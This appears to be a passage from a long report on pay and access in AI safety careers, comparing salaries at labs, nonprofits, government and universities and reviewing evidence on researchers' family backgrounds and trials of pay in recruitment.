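In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised packages of £65,000 to £75,000 for its most junior technical researchers and £85,000 to £95,000 one level up. These included an allowance for technical skills on top of ordinary civil service pay.

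University pay is lower still for people at the start of their careers. The US National Science Foundation's main fellowship for doctoral students has recently paid $37,000 a year. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts postdoc pay at around $50,000, using the foundation's data. Assistant professors of computer science in the US typically earn more than $100,000 for nine months' work, and many add to this with summer grants.

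| Employer | Type | Research role | Base pay a year | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Researcher, several levels | $350,000–$850,000 | None |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Frontier lab | Alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, London | Frontier lab | Alignment researcher | £260,000–£370,000 ($351,000–$500,000) | Yes |
| METR | Nonprofit | Researcher | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
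| OpenAI | Frontier lab | Alignment researcher | $250,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Apollo Research, London | Public benefit corporation | Researcher | £100,000–£200,000 ($135,000–$270,000) | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | None |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Research engineer | $100,000–$190,000 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Researcher, two lowest levels | £65,000–£95,000 ($88,000–$128,000) | None |
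| US university | University | Assistant professor | Over $100,000 for nine months | None |
| US university | University | Postdoc | About $50,000 | None |
| US university | University | Doctoral student | About $37,000 | None |

Pay can differ more between two nonprofits in the same city than between a nonprofit and a lab. METR's lowest salary is about $64,000 below Anthropic's and slightly above OpenAI's. FAR.AI's lowest salary is more than $185,000 below METR's, although both have offices in Berkeley.

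Some of that difference may come from where people live. FAR.AI hires in most countries and sets pay partly by location, so its lowest salaries may go to people in cheaper places. Such adjustments can be large. Resolution, the new research organisation described earlier, pays its most junior research engineers $236,000 if they work in person and $141,000 if they work remotely, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Engineers one level up get $346,000 and $208,000. A junior engineer who can't relocate therefore earns $95,000 less a year, though she may save a good deal on rent.

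Resolution's scale also separates junior pay from senior pay, whereas most other employers give one wide range for everybody. A recent MATS fellow might not get an offer from those employers, and if she did, she should expect to be near the bottom of the range. Anthropic doesn't require formal credentials, but it wants significant engineering experience. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role pays $295,000 to $445,000 and is aimed at people with at least two years in AI safety and four in research engineering.

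Pay is also changing quickly. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000. By June, the bottom of the range had risen by 14%. An old METR notice compared its pay with that of Bay Area technology companies, excluding shares, whereas METR's *Careers* now offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". The labs have been raising pay too. At the start of the year, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for the San Francisco job. Within a few months, the minimum had risen by 11% and the maximum by 47%, though the maximum may have risen because Anthropic opened the job to more senior people.

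### What the shares are worth

OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) lists "generous equity" and performance bonuses on top of a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Equity means shares in the company, or a right to receive them later. The labs don't state its value in these advertisements, so an applicant can't work out her full pay until she has an offer.

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, often over four years. If a researcher gets $400,000 in shares on those terms and leaves after two years, she keeps half. By then, her half may be worth far more or far less than $200,000. She may also be unable to sell her shares until the company goes public or arranges a sale.

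Shares are more useful to people who already have money. A researcher with savings can hold them for ten years and accept the risk, but one with $60,000 of student debt has to make this month's payment, and a bank may not count unsold shares towards a mortgage deposit. The researcher with debt might sensibly prefer an extra $50,000 in salary to $100,000 in shares.

Apollo seems to have added equity without cutting salaries. Its October 2025 benefits list didn't include equity, but by May 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board was listing an Apollo job with equity and the same salary range of £100,000 to £200,000. The board's summary is AI-generated, so applicants may want to confirm the details with Apollo.

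Donated lab shares may eventually pay for work at nonprofits. Anthropic matches some of the shares its employees donate, though giving shares away is easiest for people without debts.

### Why a few researchers earn $30 million

Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers' pay ranges from about $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for a few stars, more than 600 times as much. The estimates for the stars come from news reports. The table above leaves out the estimates for ordinary lab researchers because they come from Levels.fyi, where people report their own pay anonymously. Epoch AI suggests that most of the stars' colleagues earn about a million dollars a year. If so, they get at least as much in shares and bonuses as in salary.

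Epoch AI thinks much of the stars' pay comes from what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small difference in ability can produce a huge difference in pay if one person's work reaches a very large market and an employer can't make up for lower quality by hiring more people. An actor can reach millions of viewers at once, while a truck driver delivers one load at a time. In American labour statistics, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, compared with 1.4 times the median for truck drivers at the same percentile.

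Frontier labs meet both conditions. An improvement to ChatGPT reaches almost a billion users, and a lab has enough computing power for only a limited number of large experiments. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten. A star researcher would get useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher would get them from two. Hiring another very good researcher wouldn't help much because she would learn from the same two experiments. If the third insight were worth $50 million, the lab could afford to pay the star up to $50 million more, even though the star is only slightly better.

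Competition raises pay further. If a lab thinks the first company to automate most work will make trillions of dollars, it may pay a lot for a slightly better chance of being first. Epoch AI acknowledges that high pay may also have other explanations, for example the trade secrets researchers know and the teams many of them manage. It knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, so the superstar explanation is plausible but hard to test.

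The pay of star researchers shouldn't matter much to a graduate choosing between FAR.AI and Anthropic. Labs pay stars for experience and a reputation that she doesn't have yet. If she had a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning $30 million a year, that chance would add $3,000 a year to the expected value of the lab offer, while the difference between her two starting salaries could be over $200,000.

Average pay can mislead a job seeker comparing employers. If nine people on a team earn $1 million and one earns $30 million, the average is $3.9 million, almost four times what most of them earn. A job seeker would learn more by asking each employer what it pays people with similar experience.

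### Does very high pay harm public science?

In the *Nature* essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that the labs' spending on star researchers harms universities. They cite a four-year, $250 million package that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. That comes to $62.5 million a year, enough to pay nearly 220 people METR's lowest research salary.

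Their main concern is that universities lose people who would have followed their curiosity or criticised companies independently. They cite a 2025 paper that used a model based on nearly seven million research papers and found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

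This is good evidence that companies recruit heavily among young, successful researchers, but the figure may be less dramatic than it sounds. It compares two very different groups without giving the share of either that leaves. If one veteran in 5,000 moves in a given year, for example, one in 50 of the young researchers does. The paper also covers AI research as a whole, not safety research specifically. A safety researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic may continue similar work, though she gives up some independence from the company whose models she studies.

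Sanders and Schneier also argue that science depends more on teams than on lone geniuses. A study of papers published between 1900 and 2011 found that papers by larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. This weakens the case for spending everything on one person, but a lab can pay large salaries and still work in teams. Anthropic describes its staff as a single team working on a few large projects, and Sanders and Schneier cite Google DeepMind's research on protein structure as an example of what a strong institution can do.

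Their recommendations for universities are more useful to newcomers. They want universities to pay doctoral students and postdocs more and to limit pay rises for well-known professors. A university that cancelled a $40,000 rise for one professor could give four postdocs $10,000 each. That would help someone on $50,000, but $60,000 is still half of FAR.AI's minimum for a research scientist. The professor might also leave for a lab.

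One proposal is for universities to compete by offering intellectual freedom. Studies cited in support found that companies can hire researchers for about 20% less if they allow them to publish. At that rate, a researcher would accept $280,000 with the right to publish instead of $350,000 without it, but few would accept $50,000. OpenAI also expects its alignment oversight researchers to publish some of their work, so universities aren't the only employers that allow it.

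### Savings after five years

Suppose an unmarried researcher in the Bay Area has three offers: $150,000 from one nonprofit, $285,000 from another and $350,000 from a frontier lab. FAR.AI's range includes the first salary, and the other two are close to METR's and Anthropic's minimums. Each month she pays $3,000 in rent, $1,000 towards her student loans and $2,500 for everything else, which comes to $78,000 a year. Assume that income and payroll taxes take 32%, 37% and 39% of the three salaries, and that neither her pay nor her costs change.

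| Offer | Salary | After tax | Left after spending | Saved in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-paying nonprofit | $150,000 | $102,000 | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| Higher-paying nonprofit | $285,000 | $179,600 | $101,600 | $508,000 |
| Frontier lab | $350,000 | $213,500 | $135,500 | $677,500 |

The lab offer leaves her $557,500 better off than the lower-paying nonprofit's offer would, not counting any shares. Suppose the lab also gives her $100,000 a year in shares, which she can eventually sell for what they were worth when she received them. If she pays 45% tax on them, they add another $275,000 over the five years.

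The higher-paying nonprofit is $169,500 behind the lab on salary, but a good pension could close much of that gap. METR matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. On $285,000, that is worth $22,800 a year, or $114,000 over five years, if she contributes the same amount. The lab may also contribute to her pension, so she should compare the two schemes.

A postdoc on $50,000 couldn't afford this budget. After tax at 19%, he would have $40,500, just over half of what the researcher spends. Universities in expensive cities often pay above the average, but he would probably still have to share a flat and, if his lender allowed it, postpone paying off his loans.

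If the researcher has a child who costs $30,000 a year, mostly in childcare, the lab offer is still worth $557,500 more over five years than the lower-paying nonprofit's. But she can save $105,500 a year on the lab salary, while on the nonprofit salary she falls $6,000 short every year. Unless she can move somewhere cheaper or find cheaper childcare, she has to turn down the nonprofit job, however much she prefers the work.

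Family money has the opposite effect. If a colleague takes the same $150,000 job, has no loans or children and lives rent-free in a flat her parents own, she saves $72,000 a year. After five years she has saved $360,000, three times as much as the researcher in the original example.

### Earning first and moving later

People without family money can save in a better-paid job first. If the single researcher had $60,000 of student debt and put all her savings towards it, she could repay it in about 20 months at the lower-paying nonprofit or about five months at the lab, ignoring interest. After repaying it at the lab, she could move to the nonprofit and keep an extra $12,000 a year.

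She could do this without working on AI. Some people in AI safety wouldn't take a frontier lab job to pay off a loan because they think these jobs speed up dangerous technology. Ordinary software jobs can also pay well. In its guide to technical research, 80,000 Hours put the median compensation of a Bay Area software engineer at $222,000 in 2020. Someone who saved $50,000 a year for three years would have $150,000, enough to cover the researcher's whole budget for 23 months or the parent's $6,000 annual shortfall for 25 years.

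Some nonprofits want people who have taken this route. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* role, which pays $150,000 to $250,000, is open to experienced software engineers moving into AI safety. Applicants usually do a paid work trial of one or two weeks, so someone with a job may have to use much of their annual leave. FAR.AI may be able to assess applicants another way if they can't do the trial.

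Three years is a long delay in a field that changes this fast, though, and people often get used to spending what they earn. An engineer with a large mortgage may find a $150,000 salary harder to accept at 32 than she would have at 25. If her employer pays partly in shares, she may also forfeit a large unvested portion by leaving. And many people, including policy researchers and most teachers, can't get a well-paid technology job in the first place.

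### Do AI safety nonprofits already pay enough?

The typical full-time American worker earns a little over $60,000 a year. FAR.AI's minimum of $100,000 is well above that, and METR and Redwood pay several times the typical wage. 80,000 Hours says that smaller organisations and nonprofits in AI safety pay competitive wages to attract good people. If a researcher can live comfortably on $285,000, a lab's offer of $350,000 isn't much of a barrier to taking the lower-paid job.

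This is true of anyone who gets a job at METR or Redwood, including people who don't do research. 80,000 Hours lists an IT administrator's job at Redwood at $250,000 to $300,000 and a job running its personnel operations at $200,000 to $250,000. Both are open to people with one to four years' experience. Redwood's salaries for researchers may match those of the best-paid lab teams. Its range for them is $350,000 to $850,000, the same as in *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team Autonomy*, a reposted advertisement that appears to come from Anthropic.

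A nonprofit can also be the easier choice for foreign researchers. METR says it can probably sponsor them for H-1B visas outside the annual cap, so they wouldn't have to enter the lottery.

But these very high salaries are mostly in Berkeley. In London, Anthropic's minimum salary of £260,000 is four times the AI Security Institute's £65,000 and more than two and a half times Apollo's £100,000. A Londoner with children could easily struggle to pay the rent on the Institute's public-sector salary.

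There are also few such jobs. 80,000 Hours lists Redwood as having no more than ten employees and five open roles, while thousands of people finish fellowships each year. High pay may make these jobs harder for beginners to get, because an experienced engineer can now leave a lab for METR without much of a pay cut. METR is looking for people who already know how to do advanced machine-learning research, and someone straight out of a three-month fellowship will often lose to an applicant with five years at OpenAI.

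A good salary also comes too late to pay for the training that leads to it. Six months of full-time study would cost the single researcher $39,000 at her current rate of spending. She could save that much in less than five months, but only once she had the $285,000 job.

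## Do people in AI safety come from better-off families?

People in AI safety probably do come from better-off families, but no survey of AI safety researchers or fellows appears to have published figures on their parents' education, their childhood household income, or the savings and debts they had when they started. The nearest evidence comes from a 2020 survey of effective altruists, some of whom work in AI safety, and from two large studies of American academics.

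Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, came closest to describing the field itself, but they published no results on family background. They surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, and recruited nearly all of them through a post on the online forum LessWrong. The published results cover age, gender, politics, personality and time in the field.

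Berg and colleagues also asked researchers to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. More than 70% were very willing to wait. Someone who can't pay this month's rent has a good reason to take the smaller sum, so this could mean that most of the researchers were financially comfortable. It could equally mean that people who worry about the long-term future are patient, which is how Berg and colleagues interpret it.

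In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to study why organisations struggle to hire. The study was not about entrants' family backgrounds.

### First-generation students among effective altruists

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.2% of the 2,166 effective altruists who gave valid responses said they were in the first generation of their family to attend university. The share was 11.5% among those living in the United States and 20.5% among those living in Britain.

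The American figure is far below the 33% of US students in 2011–12 whose parents had not attended college, but Rethink Priorities warns that the comparison isn't straightforward. The share of first-generation students has been falling in the United States, so 33% may be too high a benchmark for younger respondents. The share also varies between countries, and some people who live in America went to university elsewhere. The survey also reached an unusually large number of people from elite universities, which admit fewer first-generation students (about 15% at Harvard).

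Elite universities may not account for the whole difference. If every American respondent had gone to a university like Harvard, the expected figure would still be about 15%, not 11.5%. The remaining gap is small enough to come from chance or from the wording of the question. For example, someone whose aunt went to university but whose parents did not might say she wasn't in the first generation of her family to go. Rethink Priorities gives no benchmark for Britain, so it is hard to say whether 20.5% is high or low.

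The survey is even less informative about AI safety, because effective altruists also work on global poverty, animal welfare and other causes, and many people have joined AI safety since 2020. Suppose 300 of the 2,166 respondents worked in AI safety. The overall share of first-generation students would be 17.2% if none of those 300 were first-generation students and 20% of the other respondents were. It would also be 17.2% if 40% of the 300 were and about 14% of the others were.

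Rethink Priorities also asked respondents whether money or unstable employment had been a major source of worry for them or their families during childhood. Only a small minority said that it often or always had been, but this doesn't show that most grew up rich. Other surveys don't ask this question, so the result can't be compared with the general population. The answers also depend on temperament and on what respondents knew as children. Anxious children may remember more worry even if their families were comfortable, and some parents hide their debts from their children.

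Rethink Priorities acknowledges that nobody knows how well the respondents represent effective altruists in general. A later round of the survey, in 2024, drew 2,078 responses, but its published demographic results don't include family background. When a reader suggested adding questions about income and financial stability, one of the organisers agreed they would be interesting.

### Are researchers in other fields any different?

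One member of the effective altruism community wrote in an online discussion that a surprising number of the researchers they knew had highly accomplished parents, and that many had grown up in or married into fairly affluent, scientific families. The writer believed that nonprofit work attracts people who are already financially secure, because it often pays modestly but is prestigious and satisfying. The writer was referring to ordinary employees as well as famous philosophers, and said that they had been fortunate themselves.

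The writer was mainly concerned with how people judge one another. Someone whose colleague achieves more may assume the colleague is cleverer or works harder, when useful contacts and not having to worry about rent may also have helped. People rarely talk about their family's money, so these advantages are easy to miss.

Several people were unconvinced. One replied that the statement would also be true of professors, or even of researchers in general. Another said that effective altruist organisations pay more than most charities and that several people they knew had got a raise by joining one. The original writer accepted that the pattern might not be unusual and said they only meant that it existed in this community too.

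This is one person's impression of their acquaintances, and a well-connected person may know an unusually privileged group. The reply about professors is easier to check. Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, surveyed professors in eight subjects, including computer science, physics, psychology and history. Between 2017 and 2020 they contacted 46,692 tenure-track professors (those with permanent posts or jobs that could lead to one) at American departments that award doctorates. Of these, 7,204 (15.4%) gave their parents' education.

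Among these professors, 22.2% had a parent with a PhD, compared with 0.9% of American adults around the time the professors were born. More than half had a parent with a master's degree or a PhD. In computer science, the subject closest to technical AI safety, 26% had a parent with a PhD.

Morgan and colleagues estimate that professors are 12 to 25 times as likely as the general population to have a parent with a PhD. The upper figure comes from dividing 22.2% by 0.9%. The lower one allows for the fact that most children have two parents, and so two chances of having one with a doctorate. They also estimate the chance that the child of someone with a PhD will become a professor:

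**P(professor | PhD parent) = P(PhD parent | professor) × P(professor) ÷ P(PhD parent)**

Putting 0.222, 0.004 and 0.009 into the right-hand side gives just under 10%. This is too high, because the 0.004 covers everyone who works in higher education, including people who aren't on the tenure track. The 12-to-25 range doesn't depend on that number, so it is more reliable.

A PhD is a poor measure of wealth, since a plumber with his own firm may earn more than a history lecturer. Morgan and colleagues therefore asked professors where they grew up and looked up average incomes for those postcodes. The median was $73,000, compared with $59,000 for the whole country. About three-quarters of the professors had parents who mainly owned their home. These figures suggest that professors tended to come from comfortable families more than very rich ones, though a postcode average can hide large differences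 between neighbours.

Here are the most comparable figures on parents who didn't go to university:

| Group | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US students, 2011–12 | 33% | Parents had not attended college |
| People with US doctorates | 25.2% | Parents had a high-school education or less |
| Effective altruists living in Britain | 20.5% | First generation of family at university |
| US professors, eight subjects | 19.2% | Parents had a high-school education or less |
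| US computer science professors | 17.4% | Parents had a high-school education or less |
| All effective altruists surveyed | 17.2% | First generation of family at university |
| Harvard students | About 15% | First-generation students |
| Effective altruists living in the US | 11.5% | First generation of family at university |

The definitions differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. Still, effective altruists as a whole look much like computer science professors. The professors in the study were born in 1967 on average, when fewer parents had been to college, so similar percentages imply that professors are more privileged relative to their generation. The person who compared effective altruist researchers with professors was probably right.

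AI safety recruits from universities that have already selected for people with educated parents, so a high share of educated parents in the field would not be enough to show that its own costs keep people out. The pattern could still be harmful, because universities may lose talented people from poorer families too.

### Academics from the same doctoral programmes

In *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) compared people with American doctorates in science, engineering, health and social science to see whether family background still matters once people have the same qualifications. Their data came from a large government survey and covered 1993 to 2021. The main comparison was between people whose parents had no four-year degree and people who had a parent with a graduate degree other than a PhD, such as a medical or law degree. It excluded children of PhD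 holders because they may have advantages specific to academia.

The two groups grew up with very different household incomes. In 1992, the average was $29,300 for households in which neither parent had a degree and $66,200 for those with a parent in the graduate-degree group.

Stansbury and Rodriguez adjusted for the university and subject of the doctorate, as well as race, gender and country of birth. After these adjustments, people whose parents had no degree were as likely as the comparison group to end up with a permanent academic post. But among people with permanent posts, those whose parents had no degree were 10% less likely to work at one of the most research-intensive universities and earned about 3% less.

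This seems to conflict with Morgan and colleagues' finding that 22.2% of professors have a parent with a PhD, compared with 11.8% of doctoral graduates. They took this as a sign that universities lose talented people at that stage. Differences in who the studies covered may partly explain the conflict. Morgan and colleagues surveyed only departments that award doctorates, so they missed professors at teaching colleges, where more people from less educated families may work. They also compared professors with all doctoral graduates, including many from universities that place few people in academic jobs.

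Stansbury and Rodriguez tested several explanations for the gap. Differences in published research accounted for at most two-fifths of the gap in the ranking of the universities where people had permanent posts. Adjusting for student debt or for how far from home people worked made no difference. The gap was similar for people with and without children.

They think much of the rest comes from professional contacts and from knowing how academics are expected to speak and behave. They couldn't test this directly, but academics whose parents had no degree had fewer co-authors per paper. These academics were also 18% less likely to win a grant from the National Science Foundation than colleagues with similar publication records at the same university. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 academics, many described unwritten rules that nobody had explained to them. One mechanical engineer wrote,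 "I didn't know what I didn't know". Only 12% of those invited took the survey, and people with strong opinions about class may have been more likely to reply.

Someone in the online discussion had a similar experience with nonprofits. They noticed within a month that family background mattered in academia, but took several years to see it in the nonprofit world, where career paths are less clear. When they saw an employee who had been to a university like theirs, they assumed they could soon get a similar job. They didn't know about the low-paid volunteer roles the employee had taken first, or how much the employee had learned from their parents. As a result, they set their goals too high and almost gave up.

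People from less educated families also seem to be at a disadvantage in companies. Among people with doctorates who worked in industry, those whose parents had no degree earned about 2% less than former classmates from more educated families, and the gap grew over their careers. If that applies to AI safety, some people from poorer families may enter the field but end up in less influential jobs. A survey that only counted who had entered the field would not show this.

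### Three possible explanations

If AI safety researchers do come from better-off families, the costs described earlier are an obvious explanation. Morgan and colleagues suggest that family background may similarly affect whether people can afford to stay in academia while they look for a job.

The finding about student debt may not apply to AI safety, because doctoral students usually have a stipend throughout and many people entering AI safety don't. Steady income may be part of the reason people from poorer families stay in academia at the same rate as their classmates. The academic data can't show what would happen on a route with more gaps in income.

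Another explanation is that AI safety recruits heavily from elite universities, whose students tend to come from richer families. In the 2020 survey, 8.7% of effective altruists had attended Oxford or Cambridge. By 2024, almost 30% of respondents had attended one of the world's top 25 universities. *On Elitism in EA*, an essay on hiring in the movement, says that favouring people from elite universities can be useful for some senior jobs but misses great candidates who never had access to those universities.

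Employers may not be selecting for elite universities deliberately. A manager at one effective altruist research organisation, which had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs, said that people from Harvard and Oxford didn't seem to do better on its tests. When a colleague doubted this, the manager checked where staff had studied or done research. Of 41 staff, 13 had been at a top-25 university, as had five of the 12 who managed people. The manager admitted that this might undercut the claim. The organisation didn't collect the same information about applicants, so nobody could tell whether those from top universities had been hired at a higher rate.

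Elite universities can also give people time to get involved. A commenter on the essay cited figures from a student newspaper showing that 20% of Oxford students had jobs, compared with 57% nationally. Students who don't need a job have more free evenings for an AI safety reading group. Oxford discourages undergraduates from relying on paid work during term, so some may have help from family and others may have scholarships.

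People from different backgrounds may also differ in how much they want to work in AI safety. Someone who grew up poor might care more about poverty than about the risks of future AI systems, or might prefer a job that her parents understand. There is little evidence for or against this. Stansbury and Rodriguez didn't ask about AI, but they found that people with doctorates placed the same importance on a job's contribution to society whatever their parents' education. This makes it less likely that people with less educated parents are less interested in socially useful work in general.

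A lack of money or awareness is easily mistaken for a lack of interest. A graduate who sends $500 a month to her parents may say she isn't interested in a three-month fellowship when she actually can't afford to be unemployed afterwards. Many people have also never heard of AI safety jobs, especially if nobody at their university works in the field.

### What data would tell them apart?

Each explanation predicts that people from poorer families will become scarcer at a different point:

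| Explanation | Where the gap would open | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry costs | Between free part-time courses and full-time steps | Equally qualified people leave more often if they have little savings |
| Elite universities | In outreach and selection | The gap mostly disappears among graduates of the same university |
| Interest | Before the first course | Students who know about the jobs and could afford to take them still prefer other work |

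Course providers and fellowships could follow the same people from course to application to acceptance. Suppose first-generation students make up 20% of people on a free course, 12% of those who then apply for fellowships and 12% of those accepted. Their share fell before anyone read an application, so biased selection is unlikely to be the cause. If the people who didn't apply had mostly run out of savings, cost would be the more likely reason.

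If the share of first-generation applicants fell between application and acceptance instead, the cause would be harder to identify. Reviewers might be favouring famous universities, or wealthier applicants might have had more time to produce good work. A fellowship could check by hiding university names from reviewers on a random half of applications. If first-generation applicants did better in that half, seeing the names was hurting their chances. If the results were the same, the fellowship could look at how many unpaid hours each applicant had spent preparing.

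Interest in AI safety is best measured before people have spent money trying to enter the field. Researchers could survey computer science students at several universities, explain what AI safety jobs involve, and ask who would take one if it matched their best other offer in pay and length. Asking the same students about a three-month contract would show how much of the difference between those from richer and poorer families comes from job insecurity.

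Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) point out that most organisations don't collect data on the class background of their staff. AI safety programmes could start with a few optional questions:

- What was the highest level of education either parent had reached when the applicant was 14?
- In which country did the applicant grow up?
- How many months could they live on their savings?
- Could their family or partner support them if those ran out?

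The country matters because parents were much less likely to have a degree in some countries than in others. Programmes would have to keep the answers from the people who choose fellows, since applicants might otherwise worry that disclosing rich parents or a lack of money would count against them.

One programme's results would not be very precise. If 17% of a random sample of 100 fellows were first-generation students, the true share could easily be between 10% and 24%. With 1,000 fellows, the range would be about 15% to 19%. If the programmes asked the same questions and pooled the answers, they could reach 1,000 fellows within a year, by Zurek's estimate of how many people complete fellowships.

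## Would higher pay for newcomers widen access?

Higher pay widens access only if it brings in capable people who couldn't otherwise afford to come. It might instead go to people who would have come anyway, or attract richer applicants who then win the places. Economists have studied this in other kinds of work by varying pay at random, so that differences in who applied or accepted came from the pay rather than the employer or city.

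### A few hundred dollars at the right time

Teach For America (TFA) is a selective American nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach for two years in schools in low-income areas. Many recruits finish university in May and start teaching around September, so they have to pay for a move and a summer's living costs before they are first paid. TFA offers grants and interest-free loans to help. In *Liquidity Affects Job Choice* (2019), Coffman, Conlon and colleagues increased these offers for a random subset of the 7,295 people who applied for help before starting between 2015 and 2017.

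The extra money made no difference for most people, but it made a large difference for the poorest tenth, even though Teach For America (TFA) was already offering them about $5,000 each. In this group, 61% of those who got the ordinary offer became TFA teachers. An extra $600 in loans raised that share by 12.2 percentage points, an extra $600 in grants by 11.4 points, and an extra $1,200 in grants by 17.1 points.

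An effect that appears in only one tenth of a sample may be a fluke, so Coffman and colleagues ran the experiment for a third year and got almost the same result. That year they also offered better-off applicants an extra $1,800, which still didn't change their decisions.

The loans worked as well as the grants, although recruits had to pay them back. This suggests that the neediest recruits needed cash over the summer rather than higher pay. A later survey supports this. People in the neediest tenth who took private-sector jobs reported earning $42,692 a year on average, slightly less than the $43,268 reported by those who taught for TFA. Among those on the ordinary offer who needed more money, 24% of the neediest group had been refused credit, compared with 14% of the others. Only about half the neediest group answered the survey, so its results are less reliable than the experiment's.

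Like a TFA recruit, a newcomer with a fellowship offer in another city has passed a hard selection process and has to spend money before earning any. But the TFA recruits could expect two years' salary, whereas a fellow can expect about three months' stipend. The experiment is also weak evidence about people who are still studying alone. An extra $600 would cover only nine days of expenses for the graduate described at the start, who spends $2,000 a month and has no offer.

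### Advertised pay in Mexico and Uganda

The TFA applicants had already decided to apply. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) examined whether pay changes who applies, using a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest areas. The programme randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month.

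The better-paid sites attracted 26% more applicants each, though that difference could have been due to chance. Their applicants were clearly different, having earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the higher wage raised the share of job offers accepted from 42.9% to 58%. Greater distance from home made people less likely to accept a job at the lower wage, but hardly mattered at the higher one.

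This helps an employer who wants better applicants more than it helps a poor applicant who has to compete with them. The number of applicants per site who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos a month roughly doubled. A fellowship that raised its stipend could see a similar change. Suppose it has 100 applicants, 20 of whom have little savings, and the higher stipend attracts another five with little savings and 40 experienced engineers. The share with little savings falls from 20% to 17%, and those applicants face stronger competition for the same places.

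An experiment in Uganda, reported in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), gives more reason to worry about motivation. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give health advice and checkups and earn money by selling goods such as soap and salt. Deserranno varied the earnings that BRAC advertised across 315 communities. Some leaflets advertised at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), and others up to 200,000 (about $59). Both figures came from the earnings of existing promoters, and the terms of the job were the same everywhere.

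J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that advertising the high earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low one. But women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the high figure. In a separate experiment, 47% of women shown the high figure thought people did the job mainly to earn money, compared with 40% of those shown the low one. Promoters recruited with the high figure did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

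Some of the promoters may have quit out of disappointment. A woman who had seen 200,000 shillings advertised and earned 20,000 had good reason to leave, even if she cared about health. When Deserranno adjusted for how socially motivated the promoters were, the difference in quitting shrank by 40%, so motivation seems to explain part of it. A fellowship that advertises a fixed stipend and pays it wouldn't cause this disappointment.

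Deserranno thinks the advertised pay mattered because the job was new to these villages and women used the pay to guess what it involved. Many people applying to MATS already know what it does. Someone outside the field who sees $3,850 a week for an Anthropic fellowship knows less, and might assume it is an ordinary technology job. A clear description of the work would probably help more than a lower stipend.

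| Experiment | What varied | Who responded to more money | Did it bring in poorer people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach For America | $600 to $1,800 more before the job began | The neediest tenth | Yes |
| Mexico | Monthly wage of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos | People with higher past pay and test scores | No sign of it |
| Uganda | Advertised earnings, with the same actual terms | People who had never volunteered in health care | No clear difference in income |

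Only TFA checked people's finances before giving them money, and only TFA clearly brought in more people who were short of money. None of the experiments involved AI safety, but they suggest that a general pay rise is an unreliable way to widen access.

### Does low pay select for commitment?

Some AI safety organisations have deliberately paid less than the market. Before FTX collapsed, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, offered salaries 30% below industry pay, starting at $150,000. The Long-Term Future Fund often applied the same discount to grants. In an online discussion of the policy, supporters said it helped find people who cared about the mission.

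One supporter of paying people less the more they share an organisation's values compared the policy to two neighbours who both want a hedge between their gardens. If one is a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour, it seems fair for her to charge her neighbour less, because she gets a hedge too. Someone replied that this reasoning fails when the hedge benefits many other people, since the landscaper then bears a large share of the cost of something everyone enjoys. Reducing the risk from advanced AI benefits many people in the same way. Another critic pointed out that the policy gives people a reason to hide how much they care.

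A pay cut does test commitment to some extent. Suppose a fellowship pays *s*, another job would pay *w* over the same three months, and *v* is the amount of pay a person would willingly give up to do AI safety work. She wants the fellowship if:

**s + v ≥ w**

A lower stipend puts off people who would give up little pay to do this work (those with a low *v*). But an applicant who wants the fellowship also needs enough cash to pay her bills when they arrive. Suppose two people could each earn $24,000 elsewhere and would each give up $10,000 of that to do this work. Both want a fellowship that pays $15,000, but each has to spend $4,000 on a move before the first payment. The one with $6,000 in savings can go, while the one with $500 can't.

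Raising the stipend by $3,500 would help someone who needs that amount to move only if the money arrived before the move. It would also make the fellowship more attractive to people who care less about the work. A $3,500 loan would let her move without changing what the fellowship is worth to anyone else. Organisers who believe low pay selects for commitment can therefore keep the stipend low and lend money to people who need it.

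Lightcone's salaries are also weak evidence for how low a newcomer's pay should be. One person in the discussion couldn't see why $150,000 would be too little for anyone, except perhaps someone buying a house or sending a child to college. Someone replied that these are extremely normal things to want. Both would be much harder to afford on £6,000 for nine weeks than on a $150,000 salary.

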